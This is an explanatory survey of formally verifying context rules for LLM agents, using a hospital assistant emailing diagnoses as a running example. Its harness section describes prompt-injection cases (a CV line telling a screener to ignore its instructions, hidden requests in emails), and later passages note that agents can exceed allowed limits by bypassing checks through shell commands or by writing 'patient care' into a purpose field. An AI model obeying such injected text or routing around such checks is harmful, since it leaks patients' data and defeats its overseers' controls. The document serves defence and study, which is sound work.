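# Formal verification of context rules in LLM systems: what can be proved

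## Context rules and what it means to prove one

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise written statement of what it must do. Engineers developed it for hardware, compilers and operating systems, and researchers now also apply it to systems built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating neural networks behind chatbots and AI assistants. One target is context rules. A context rule permits or forbids a disclosure or an action depending on the context: who is asking, where each piece of data came from, what purpose it serves, and what has happened before. A set of these rules in formal notation is a context logic. *Context Logic and Tree Update* (Calcagno, Gardner and Zarfaty, 2005) introduced an unrelated program logic of the same name for reasoning about changes to tree-shaped data such as XML.

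The idea behind context rules comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which predates language models. It holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of leaks in conversations between AI agents, gives the example of a patient who expects a physician to see their medical data and a bank loan officer not to see it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) breaks each flow of information into five parts: the sender, the recipient, the person the data concerns, the type of information, and the condition that allows the sharing. Changing any one of these can make a proper disclosure improper.

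### The same sentence, allowed and forbidden

Suppose an AI assistant in a hospital can read patient records and send email. Its one rule is that it may send a diagnosis to the clinician treating the patient, but to a life insurer only after the patient has consented. The assistant may email "The patient has type 2 diabetes" to the clinician. Emailing the same sentence to the insurer breaks the rule before the patient signs a consent form, but not afterward. Since the wording is identical in all three cases, a filter that checks only the wording cannot enforce the rule.

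The example follows US law fairly closely. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) summary of the federal health-privacy rule, a provider may disclose health information for treatment without the patient's authorization, but needs written authorization to disclose it to a life insurer for coverage purposes. The example uses a life insurer because a provider doesn't need authorization for payment disclosures, such as a claim to a health insurer.

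Hospitals use such software. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 28% of organisations had AI agents in production, according to a survey of 250 health security and AI officials. The survey was done for Imprivata, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, so the figure deserves some caution. The article also describes a 2024 case in Ontario, in which a note-taking agent joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation, transcribed their discussion of seven patients, and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Nobody had attacked the system, but the agent sent out information that was proper to share in the meeting but not in that email.

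### The model and its harness

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a language model as a machine for continuing text. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. Engineers often call the text so far the model's context, or context window. Calling it the "model's input" avoids confusion with the context on which a rule depends, which is wider. That context includes whether the patient has consented, even if no consent form ever entered the model's input.

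A model cannot send an email on its own. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, builds the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests and returns its answers. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) complains that the term is used loosely and proposes four conditions for an agent harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the model's input; and at least one control that works even if the model disobeys. A context rule that someone hopes to prove belongs among controls of this last kind. Writing "never send a diagnosis to an insurer without consent" into the model's input is worth doing, but it works only when the model complies.

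*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the loop of one harness, and the hospital assistant could work the same way. The harness first sets up standing instructions and a list of tools. It then assembles the conversation so far and calls the model. If the output is a final answer, the harness delivers it. Otherwise the output is a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something, such as "send email" with fields for the recipient and body. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and repeats the loop. When the conversation exceeds a set length, the harness compacts it. The summary might omit the patient's refusal of consent, so a rule about earlier events needs a separate record outside the model's input.

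Documents and emails also enter that input, and attackers write some of them. Prompt injection is text that the model was only meant to read but obeys as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. In the hospital, an email from the insurer could contain a hidden request to include the patient's history in the reply. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that phishing emails now carry hidden instructions for AI assistants. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes a since-repaired flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a single email could make the assistant leak sensitive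 data.

Databases had a similar problem, which programmers solved by separating commands from data. David C argues that the same solution may never exist for language models, because a model has no such boundary internally and only predicts the next token. He therefore advises developers to surround the model with deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do. These safeguards are ordinary code, which people know how to verify.

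### Traces, safety properties and monitors

Proving anything about the assistant requires a precise description of what it did. A trace is the sequence of events in one run. In one trace of the example, the assistant opens the record, emails the clinician, receives the patient's consent, and then emails the insurer. If it emailed the insurer before receiving consent, the trace would break the rule.

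A safety property is a property of single traces whose violation always occurs at some finite point and cannot be undone afterwards. The insurer half of the rule is a safety property, because consent on Tuesday does not repair an email that disclosed the diagnosis on Monday. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) accordingly defines a policy as a set of forbidden finite traces that also contains every continuation of a forbidden trace. "The assistant eventually answers every clinician" is not a safety property, because however long a clinician has waited, the answer might still come. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, uses "safety property" more broadly, for any formula of temporal logic (a logic of before and after) about a run, including formulas that a later event can still make true.

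A monitor is a program that checks each action before it happens and can stop it. In the hospital, it would hold an outgoing email to the insurer, search the earlier events for the patient's consent, and block the email if it finds none.

An assistant that never does anything satisfies every safety property under Amer and colleagues' definition, because the empty trace breaks no rule. Dantas and colleagues therefore favour a measure that counts only tasks the agent completes both correctly and safely. Some privacy requirements are not properties of single traces. Noninterference, for example, compares two runs that differ only in the secret.

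### What a proof contains

A formal proof about a system starts with a mathematical model of the system (a "formal model", to distinguish it from the language model) and a specification, which states formally what the system must always or never do. The proof then derives the specification from the formal model in steps small enough for a machine to check. Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle check such derivations, and the programming language Dafny has a verifier that automates much of the proving.

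The insurer half of the rule is simple enough to prove in words. Let the formal model have a state made of two lists, the consents received so far and the emails sent so far. Three things can happen: a consent arrives, the assistant emails a clinician, or the assistant asks to email a diagnosis to an insurer. In the last case the harness sends the email only if the patient's name is on the consent list. The specification is that every diagnosis sent to an insurer has an earlier consent from the same patient. The proof then goes by induction on the number of steps:

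- At the start the assistant has sent nothing, so the specification holds.
- Suppose it holds after some number of steps, and a consent arrives. The emails already sent keep their earlier consents, so it still holds.
- Suppose instead the assistant emails a clinician. That adds no email to an insurer, so it still holds.
- Suppose the assistant asks to email an insurer. The harness sends only if the consent is on the list, and only consents that have arrived are on the list, so it still holds.

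The specification therefore holds after any number of steps. Four short cases cover infinitely many possible runs, which testing could not do. The proof also does not depend on why the model requests to send an email, because it assumes the model may request anything of the allowed type. This is the arbitrary-oracle assumption.

Real proofs are far longer. The seL4 project, for example, proved that the C code of its microkernel, the small core of an operating system, behaves exactly as the specification describes. The project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since it finished that proof in 2009. Over the same period, small defects did turn up in each class of code that the proof left out. The project still runs hundreds of tests for every code change, some of which check whether the specification describes what the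 developers wanted.

Trustworthy Systems warns in *The Proof*, an archived page about the same kernel, that a formal proof establishes exactly what one has stated, which may differ from what one meant. The short proof above has this defect. Under the federal rule that HHS summarises, an authorization carries an expiry date and the patient may revoke it. A harness that never deletes a name from its consent list satisfies the specification but would still send the diagnosis after a revocation. Language models do not yet write specifications dependably. Dantas and colleagues found that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

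### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that a proof does not check but that must be right for the proof to hold of the real system. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the kernel's trusted base, which includes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of code that start the machine, and the hardware itself. It also includes the logic and the proof checker, though the project considers them much less likely to cause trouble than the rest. A short, explicit list lets people review those pieces by hand instead of the whole program.

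For the hospital assistant, the list would start with the consent register. If a clerk records consent under the wrong patient, the proof remains valid, but the wrong diagnosis goes out. The table that marks which addresses belong to insurers must also be right, as must whatever signals to the harness that an email contains a diagnosis. The language model should not be on the list. *AGATE* (2026), which describes a defence applied when agents call tools, does not accept the model's own claim that an action is safe or approved as a reason to allow it. It also cautions that the defence still depends on the harness even if most of the harness is left off the list. For example, the component that intercepts tool calls must still do so.

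### Weights, harness, deployment

A proof can concern three different objects, and the word "verified" in a product description may refer to any of them.

A claim about the network's weights, the numbers that are set by training and determine its outputs, would be roughly that for every input that asks for a message to an insurer and shows no consent, the output does not reveal the diagnosis. Proving it would require defining "reveals the diagnosis" for every paraphrase and then reasoning about a function with billions of parameters. Moon and Varshney (2026) argue in *Containment Verification* that no approach that acts on the model itself provides a guarantee for all cases, because each depends on some property of learned behaviour. This is their assessment of existing methods, and they do not prove that such a guarantee is impossible.

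A claim about the harness concerns conventional software. An example is that the program sends no email marked as containing a diagnosis to an insurer without prior consent, whatever tool call the model returns. Several projects verify the harness. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) verifies the deterministic computations around a model, but not the model itself. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) treats the model as an unpredictable adversary and assumes that the runtime beneath the verified parts is correct. The resulting claims are narrower. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from theirs, since both depend on what the output means. In the hospital, a proof about the harness would not show that the diagnosis is accurate, or that an unmarked remark like "I would think twice about offering her cover" reveals nothing about it.

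A patient cares whether the deployed system as a whole keeps the diagnosis from the insurer. That claim covers the operating system, the network, the mail server and the staff. To derive it from a proof about the harness, Moon and Varshney must also assume that every outside effect passes through the interface they verified. If the assistant can also run arbitrary shell commands, it may be able to reach the insurer by a route that bypasses the email check. Moon and Varshney note that a deployed guarantee can fail even after the verifier has accepted the proof, either because an effect bypasses the interface or because the formal policy does not capture the intended one.

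### Tested, bounded, proved

Evidence for a claim about any of these objects also comes in grades. Moon and Varshney distinguish empirical, distributional and universal guarantees.

The empirical grade means that a rule did not fail in the cases tested. Tests are strongest when they find failures, because a single failure refutes the claim that a rule always holds. *CI-Work* (2026) tested agents on simulated office tasks and found rates of contextual-privacy violation from 15.80% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.87% for Grok-3. Newer models have since replaced both, but the problem remains. *AgentCIScope* (2026) gives no violation rate, but it demonstrates one case in which an agent running on GPT-6 Astra violates contextual integrity while drafting an update about a job candidate from Gmail and Google Docs.

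A distributional guarantee bounds how often failures occur when inputs come from a stated distribution, for example "fewer than one in a thousand emails breaks the rule, if requests resemble last year's". A hospital that sends 10,000 such emails a day could still see up to ten violations daily on average. The bound is also of little use against an attacker, who picks the worst input he can find instead of drawing one at random. Amer and colleagues recommend this kind of guarantee for rules that depend on meaning, provided it specifies the tolerated error rate, the distribution of use and the adversary.

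A proof of the universal grade, such as the induction above, shows that no input the formal model can represent causes a failure. An email sent through a channel missing from the model does not contradict the proof, even though it can harm the patient just as much.

Moon and Varshney rank the grades by how many adversarial scenarios each covers. This ranking makes sense when the grades apply to the same claim about the same object, but it cannot be used to compare a proof about a harness's tool calls with a measured rate of indiscreet sentences in a model's answers. They also place in the distributional grade reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs, if its assumptions hold. That seems generous, since such training does not by itself produce a bound.

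## Writing context rules in logic

Contextual integrity's five-part description of a flow is close to a logical notation. When the hospital assistant emails the insurer, the hospital is the sender, the insurer the recipient, the patient the subject, and the diagnosis the information type. The condition for sharing, which the theory calls the transmission principle, is the patient's consent. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, stress that an analysis must state all five, because omitting any makes the result inconclusive. For example, "The assistant emailed a diagnosis to an insurer" does not specify whose diagnosis it was or whether that person had agreed.

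A machine can check an information flow against the norms of its setting only if someone has written those norms in a language with an exact meaning.

### Norms as formulas

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, did this for part of the theory, with Nissenbaum as a co-author. They used first-order temporal logic. Ordinary logic joins statements with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if, then" (→). First-order logic adds "for all" (∀), so one rule can cover every patient without naming any. Temporal logic adds operators for before and after, which take their truth value at a particular position in a trace:

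- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later position.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later position.
- O φ ("once"): φ holds now or held at some earlier position.
- φ S ψ ("since"): ψ holds now or held at some earlier position, and φ has held at every position after that one, up to and including now.

*Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) summarizes two kinds of norms. A positive norm allows a message *if* a condition holds, while a negative norm allows it *only if* a condition holds. Each message must satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm. A positive norm has the form θ ∧ ψ, where θ describes the people's roles and the contents of the message, and ψ describes what must happen before or after it. A negative norm has the form θ → ψ, so it has no effect on messages that θ does not describe.

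The hospital's rule needs two positive norms and one negative norm:

```
Treating     =  inrole(p₂, clinician) ∧ treats(p₂, q)
Consented    =  inrole(p₂, life-insurer) ∧ (¬revoke(q, p₂) S consent(q, p₂))
InsurerLimit =  inrole(p₂, life-insurer) → (¬revoke(q, p₂) S consent(q, p₂))

G ∀p₁ ∀p₂ ∀q ∀m.  send(p₁, p₂, m) ∧ contains(m, q, diagnosis)
                  →  (Treating ∨ Consented) ∧ InsurerLimit
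```

The last formula begins with G, so the rule applies at every position in the trace. The variables p₁, p₂, q and m stand for any sender, recipient, subject and message. The left side of the arrow describes the triggering event, in which p₁ sends p₂ a message m that contains a diagnosis of q. The right side requires the recipient to be either a clinician who treats q or a life insurer to whom q has consented. The operator S also handles revocation, which the short proof in the previous section ignored. The expression "¬revoke S consent" means that q consented at some point and has not revoked it since.

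In one trace of six events, the assistant opens the record, emails the clinician, receives the patient's consent, emails the insurer, receives a revocation, and emails the insurer again. The consent clause is false at the first two events, true at the third and fourth, and false at the last two. The formula therefore permits the first email to the insurer and fails at the second email to the insurer.

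The negative norm repeats a clause from one of the positive norms, but it matters for a doctor who treats the patient and also reviews applications for the insurer. The positive norm for clinicians would let the assistant email her the diagnosis, but the negative norm forbids this unless the patient has consented. It is unclear from the hospital's English rule whether the hospital wants that result. DeYoung and colleagues added a helpful distinction to the logic between belonging to a role and currently acting in it. If the formula tested only the role in which the doctor receives the email, she could get the diagnosis as a clinician without the patient's consent to share it with the insurer.

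### From sample clauses to whole statutes

Barth and colleagues showed that their notation could express clauses from three US privacy laws: HIPAA for health information, GLBA for financial information and COPPA for children's data online. DeYoung and colleagues tried to express all the operational parts of HIPAA and GLBA, and in doing so found what the notation lacked.

The earlier logic could not express the purpose of a disclosure. HIPAA lets a provider disclose health information for treatment, payment or its own operations, so whether a disclosure is lawful can depend on its purpose. DeYoung and colleagues added purposes and arranged them in a hierarchy, so that a disclosure made to administer a blood test, for example, counts as a disclosure for treatment.

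It also had no clock. Ordinary temporal logic records the order of events but not how far apart they are, while GLBA requires banks to send customers a privacy notice at least once a year. DeYoung and colleagues attached a time to each position and borrowed an operator, written ↓x, that stores the current time in the variable x. This operator can also express the expiry of a consent. If every consent to the insurer lasted 365 days, the hospital's consent clause would become:

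```
↓x. ( ¬revoke(q, p₂)  S  ↓y. (consent(q, p₂) ∧ x ≤ y + 365) )
```

Here x is the time of the email and y the time of the consent.

The third gap concerned a GLBA clause on passing information along. A company that receives customer data from a bank may disclose it to an outsider only if the bank could lawfully have made the same disclosure directly. The definition of "may send" therefore refers to itself. The earlier notation could not express this, because permission was only an abbreviation for a longer formula. DeYoung and colleagues added fixed-point operators, which give such circular definitions an exact meaning.

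DeYoung and colleagues left out some provisions because they do not regulate individual disclosures in operational terms. One section of GLBA requires agencies to establish "appropriate standards" for security without describing any. Under a HIPAA clause, a provider is out of compliance if it knew of a pattern of violations by a recipient, but the clause does not regulate any particular transmission. A proof of compliance with their formulas therefore covers only the part of the law that concerns identifiable acts.

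### Checking a formula against a log

In 2006 the researchers could write rules that they could not yet enforce. Datta (2018), in *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, a talk on the history of the project, notes that the original paper's automated monitoring covered only propositional temporal logic, which has no variables and no "for all".

The restriction made checking manageable because, in propositional temporal logic, each position in a trace has a fixed, finite list of facts that are true or false. A program can convert the formula into a finite-state machine, feed it the events in order, and check whether it reaches a violation state. The hospital's rule, however, has variables. With three patients and two insurers, an engineer could write out the consent clause six times, once for each pair. But every admission would then require new clauses, and writing out "for all messages"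 is impossible because there are infinitely many possible messages. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula of first-order temporal logic is satisfiable.

*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) avoids much of this difficulty by restricting quantification so that the log supplies the finitely many cases that matter. The hospital's formula ranges over all messages but constrains only sent messages, which the log lists. The method can express every HIPAA clause about transmitting information.

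Logs are also incomplete. Suppose the hospital's log shows that the assistant emailed Dr. Lee patient 7's diagnosis, but the staffing records are in another system. The algorithm of Garg and colleagues checks what it can and returns a shorter formula containing what it could not check, here "Dr. Lee treats patient 7". When the staffing records arrive, the hospital runs the algorithm again on that formula.

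A person has to judge some of the conditions that a program leaves unchecked. Datta cites a HIPAA clause that permits a disclosure to the police to identify someone who has admitted taking part in a violent crime, provided the hospital believes that the crime may have seriously harmed the victim. A program can verify the sender, the recipient's role and the type of data. Datta calls the purpose of the disclosure and the hospital's belief "grey concepts", because they can't be determined from a log. They appear in the formula as predicates without a fixed definition, and an auditor fills them in.

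An audit finds a violation only after the insurer has read the diagnosis, but checking each email before it leaves is harder. Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues explain in *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* that online monitors save time and space by storing the cases in which each part of a formula is true. A monitor can't do this when a part is true in infinitely many cases. For example, it can store the finite list of patient-insurer pairs for which "The patient has consented to this insurer" is true, but "The hospital has never sent this message" is true of every possible message except the few it has sent.

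Datta and his collaborators later simplified the language for industrial use. Policies in the resulting language, Legalease (2014), consist of nested "deny" and "allow" clauses with exceptions. For example, a policy can deny the use of IP addresses for advertising unless they are truncated. Microsoft deployed Legalease to check the programs behind Bing's advertising. A companion tool labeled the data that these programs handled, and about 200 manual annotations were enough to label 60% of the data-flow graph. Datta concedes that the policies in use were quite far from the norms of contextual integrity.

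### Cedar

For AI agents, a practical choice is an authorization language, in which each rule permits or forbids one kind of request. Cedar, which Amazon Web Services released as open source, is such a language. Each request has a principal (who acts), an action, a resource (what the action affects) and a context, which is a record of further facts that the calling program supplies. The hospital's restriction on insurers could look like this:

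```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"SendEmail", resource)
when   { resource.kind == "life-insurer" && context.hasDiagnosis }
unless { context.consentOnFile };
```

In this example the resource is the recipient's mailbox. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. This resembles the scheme of Barth and colleagues, in which a message must satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm. The hospital would therefore also need a "permit" rule for sending email, or Cedar would refuse every message.

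The rule contains no temporal operator. Cedar is stateless, so it evaluates each request independently of earlier ones. The harness has to search its records, determine whether the patient's consent is still valid, and set `consentOnFile` to true or false. Other rule languages, such as the one used by the agent framework Agent-C, express the order of events in the rule itself.

Cutler and colleagues, who introduced the language in *Cedar* (2024), modeled it in Lean and proved several properties. For example, a request that no "permit" rule covers always fails, and a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule. They also proved that Cedar's validator, which checks rules against a schema declaring what data each request must contain, rules out missing-field errors for requests that match the schema. This matters because Cedar skips any rule whose evaluation causes an error. If the harness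 omitted `consentOnFile`, Cedar would skip the ban above, and a general permission to send email would allow the diagnosis to be sent.

The production engine is a separate program written in Rust. Its developers run it and the Lean model on many random inputs and compare the results, so applying the proofs to the engine relies on testing.

Cutler and colleagues also designed Cedar so that a program can translate a set of rules into logical formulas and analyze them exactly. The hospital could check whether the rules permit any request to email a diagnosis to a life insurer when `consentOnFile` is false. A negative answer would cover all possible requests. It would hold regardless of how the language model behaves, as long as `consentOnFile` and `hasDiagnosis` are correct.

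### Translating instructions into rules

Organizations usually write their rules in English, and someone has to translate them. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, automated the translation into Cedar. All three work at Sondera, which publishes the harness they used. Their program takes an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and a policy document. It derives a Cedar schema from the tool descriptions, and Gemini 3 Pro then drafts the rules. Cedar's software checks the draft for syntax errors, conflicts with the schema, contradictions and rules that can never have an effect. Any errors go back to Gemini 3 Pro, which gets up to three more attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judges whether the rules match the English.

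Mondl and colleagues tested their program on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that handle electronic medical records. Hong and colleagues had earlier written an 88-rule English policy for the benchmark and hand-coded 23 of the rules. Mondl and colleagues fed the same policy to their program and had Claude Opus 4.7 transcribe further constraints from the earlier team's code, since nobody could have derived these from the English alone. They then replayed recorded agent runs through Cedar. Among runs recorded with the hand-coded rules active, Cedar blocked 167 of 300 on ordinary tasks and 42 of 49 on tasks designed to provoke violations.

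Mondl and colleagues take these figures as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones. The rules probably do, but the figures cannot show that they are correct. In every condition, Cedar blocked 94% to 100% of the runs that tried to write to a medical record, including all 89 such runs on ordinary tasks in the condition with the fewest restrictions. A single rule forbidding all writes would have blocked at least as many. The two rules that blocked most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before it writes. Because the runs were recorded, the agent could not respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation, as a live agent could. The study measured coverage but not how much legitimate work the rules would prevent.

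The generated rules can also lose part of the original policy's meaning. The English policy permits access to health information only for patient care. The Cedar version blocks a tool call if its "purpose" field contains anything other than the words "patient care". The model fills in that field, so an agent collecting records for a marketing campaign would pass the check by writing "patient care".

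Five of the seven privacy rules in the policy have no Cedar version, including those against helping to re-identify patients and against pasting complete records into an answer. These five concern what the agent writes, and Mondl and colleagues would need a separate classifier to detect violations.

The confirmation rule has a subtler problem. Cedar has no memory, so separate code examines the earlier events and sets a flag that shows whether the user has confirmed. The Cedar rule blocks a write if the flag is present and false. If the code that sets the flag isn't connected, the flag is absent and the rule never applies. The policy set also begins with a rule that permits everything, which reverses Cedar's usual default of refusing whatever no rule permits. Both rules are valid Cedar, and the engine would evaluate them exactly as its proofs describe.

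### Valid syntax and faithful meaning

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) studies the same translation problem for programming agents. Software projects now often include a file of instructions for these agents, such as "never use this command" or "the interface must not import from the database layer". ContextCov splits the file by heading, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" does not become a rule for the whole project. A language model rewrites each entry as a self-contained statement and, with other prompts, turns most of the statements into short Python programs that inspect commands, source code or the dependencies between modules. For rules that depend on a programmer's intent, a language model judges compliance, and its verdict produces only a warning.

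An early version of the study reported more than 46,000 checks from 723 repositories, 99.997% of them with valid syntax. That figure shows that the checks can run, but not whether they test for the right thing. For example, the instruction "Use pnpm" names a tool for installing JavaScript packages. One check might block only npm, its best-known rival. Another might block every alternative throughout the project, and a third might do so only in one folder. All three have valid syntax but enforce different rules. ContextCov picks the strictest reading and blocks npm, yarn and bun everywhere. Sharma argues that developers can correct a false alarm, while a missed violation goes unnoticed.

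The revised study covers only 12 repositories, but it does examine whether the checks match the meaning of the rules. ContextCov produced 788 checks, and 780 of the 781 generated Python programs had valid syntax. The checks reported 5,435 possible violations in the existing code. Human annotators examined a random sample of 384 and confirmed 82.81% of them; the other 66 were false alarms. The sample measures false alarms but not missed violations, because a check that looks for the wrong thing and never reports a violation would not appear in it.

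Sharma also ran a coding agent on 300 programming tasks. With feedback from ContextCov, 88.3% of the agent's final changes broke no rule, compared with 67.0% without feedback and 50.3% with feedback from a second language model. But Sharma counted violations with ContextCov's own checks, so an agent that corrected its work to satisfy them was bound to do well. On the tasks' standard tests, which provide more independent evidence, the agent solved 57.3% of the tasks with ContextCov and 53.0% without feedback, so the stricter rules did not reduce its success rate. A language model compiled the instruction files from the projects' documentation, and instructions that people write may be harder to translate.

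Automatic checks can catch some translation errors, such as contradictions or rules that are true only because they never apply. They cannot compare a formula with an intention that exists only in English or in someone's head. A second language model can attempt the comparison, as in the Cedar study, but it can also be wrong. Sharma lets developers read and edit the generated checks before using them. This doesn't prove that the translation is faithful, but the developers know what the rules were meant to say.

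A narrower policy is easier to review. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, a system that writes a new policy for each task. A language model reads the user's request and information the system already trusts, then lists which tool calls the task needs and with what arguments. Ordinary code enforces those limits. If a clinician asked the hospital assistant to send today's results to Dr. Lee, the policy might permit email only to Dr. Lee's address. The policy-writing model does not read untrusted material such as incoming emails, so an instruction hidden in an insurer's message cannot loosen the policy. The model may still be wrong about what the task requires, and even perfect enforcement would not correct that mistake.

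### Who decides which flows are proper

In all these systems, a person or a model has to decide which flows are proper. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that research on language models has mostly misunderstood this part of contextual integrity. They reviewed nine studies and concluded that eight replaced the theory's idea of privacy with another, such as keeping sensitive data secret or sharing as little as possible. Some studies gave a model a directive like "share minimal information with third parties" and relied on the model's judgment. In Nissenbaum's theory, a flow is proper if it follows the established norms of a social sphere, which has its own roles, values and purposes. Sharing a great deal can be proper, as when a patient gives a full medical history to emergency services.

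The objection also applies to rules taken from statutes. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the person's privacy. They would therefore not accept proof that software complies with HIPAA as proof that it respects privacy. Hospitals must still comply with HIPAA, so the formulas of DeYoung and colleagues remain useful to them as statements of law.

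As an alternative, Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Verifiable Contextual Integrity Norms*, proposed asking people for their privacy norms and encoding those held by a majority for enforcement. But in their later paper, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu count crowdsourced preferences, like statutes, as a stand-in for norms. Contextual integrity also includes an ethical assessment of the norms themselves, which considers who gains and loses from a new flow, how the flow affects values such as fairness, and whether it serves the purposes of its setting. Barth and colleagues formalized only the theory's descriptive part, so no formula in their tradition makes this assessment.

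In *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026), an accountable authority, rather than the model, determines in advance who may receive each document, and a label records the decision. The authority can be a person, an organization or a law. When a user asks an assistant for information, a deterministic gate reads the labels of the relevant documents and passes on only the documents that the user may see, however the request is worded. The gate checks the user's role, the setting in which that role is valid, and whether the user has an authorized relationship with the patient.

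The researchers built a synthetic clinic with 105 documents and 24 users, which gives 2,520 pairs of user and document. With labels written by hand, the gate made the intended decision in every case, permitting 259 flows and refusing 2,261. They then had six language models write the labels, in seven configurations. The models matched the human's sensitivity category for 78% to 86% of the documents, but matched the human's list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. Depending on the configuration, the gate released 9 to 64 flows that it should have refused, and refused 26 to 100 that it should have released. GPT-5.4 caused the fewest wrongful releases and the most wrongful refusals.

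One person wrote the reference labels, so some of these disagreements may be reasonable differences of opinion. The models' consistency can be measured without those labels. When the researchers had each model label the same documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed from one round to another. A majority vote over the five rounds barely helped Claude Opus 4.8, and for Claude Sonnet 5 it led to more wrongful releases than any single round.

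Thornton and colleagues also asked the models to judge 214 flows from court cases about HIPAA, this time without the gate. The most accurate model, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the courts on 87.8%. But the law prohibited only 20 of these flows, and the model would have permitted 11 of them.

Stronger models released since then might agree with the courts more often, but Thornton and colleagues' main argument doesn't depend on the strength of the model. A model can tell from a document's text that it contains a diagnosis, but usually not which staff a particular clinic has decided to trust with it. Thornton and colleagues suggest that models draft the descriptive parts of a label and that people approve the list of recipients, though they have not tested this. Their approach answers the complaint about models judging norms by keeping the ethical assessment outside the system. The gate treats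 the authority's policy as correct by definition, and a false label leads it to enforce the wrong rule.

The gate is also simpler than the hospital's rule. It doesn't check earlier events, so a patient's consent could take effect only if someone changed the list of authorized relationships. And it controls which documents reach the assistant, but not what the assistant does with them. When the treating clinician asks for a record, the gate correctly releases it. Stopping the assistant from emailing the diagnosis to the insurer would require another check before the email is sent.

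## Which context rules can be enforced exactly

A check that runs just before a system sends an email can enforce some rules without error, but for other rules no such check is possible. Whether a rule can be enforced exactly depends on its form and on what the check can observe and stop.

### Enforcing a rule by stopping the program

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors whose only action is to stop a program before its next step. Such a monitor observes a single run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. The monitor has no access to later steps, and the program might end at any moment, so it cannot allow a beginning that breaks the rule, even if later steps could bring the run into compliance. It must also stop a violating run after finitely many steps. Only safety properties meet these conditions, so Schneider concluded that these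 monitors cannot enforce any other rules.

One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in "no file read", switches to "file read" when the program first reads a file, and from then on blocks any attempt to send. The hospital's consent rule works similarly, with a two-state machine for each pair of patient and insurer. Consent switches the machine to "may send", and revocation switches it back. Basin et al. (2012) include history-based access control, in which earlier events determine what a user may do, among the rules that monitors can enforce.

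Suppose the assistant keeps a working copy of a patient's record, and the hospital requires that the copy eventually be deleted. Like the rule that the assistant eventually answers every clinician, this is not a safety property. A monitor would never have grounds to stop the assistant, and stopping it would only guarantee that it never deletes the copy. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except serve the customer, but it cannot make the seller do so.

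The deadline in "Delete the copy within 30 days" makes the rule a safety property, because a violation is plain on day 31. But a monitor that can only stop programs cannot enforce the rule, because time passes even when the program is stopped. Schneider shows that a limit counted in the program's own steps avoids this problem. The hospital could allow the assistant at most 1,000 further actions before it deletes the copy, and at the limit the monitor would refuse everything except the deletion. This rule would hold in every run, but it would not guarantee deletion, because the assistant could stop and leave the copy on the disk forever.

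Some monitors, called edit automata, can also replace, suppress or insert actions, so they could delete the copy themselves. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) reports that they enforce some properties beyond safety. Finite-state versions, the kind engineers can build, enforce only some of the regular properties (those that a finite-state machine can recognize).

A harness usually refuses a forbidden tool call and returns an error to the model instead of shutting the agent down. According to Schneider, notifying the program this way does not change which rules a monitor can enforce. He also shows that monitors running together enforce all their rules, so the hospital can write and review its rules one at a time.

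### When an exact guard exists

A monitor deals with actions, but many products inspect text before anyone reads or runs it. Amer and colleagues call such a program a guard. Their technical report is a first-version preprint that builds on classical results, but its central proof is short enough to check by hand.

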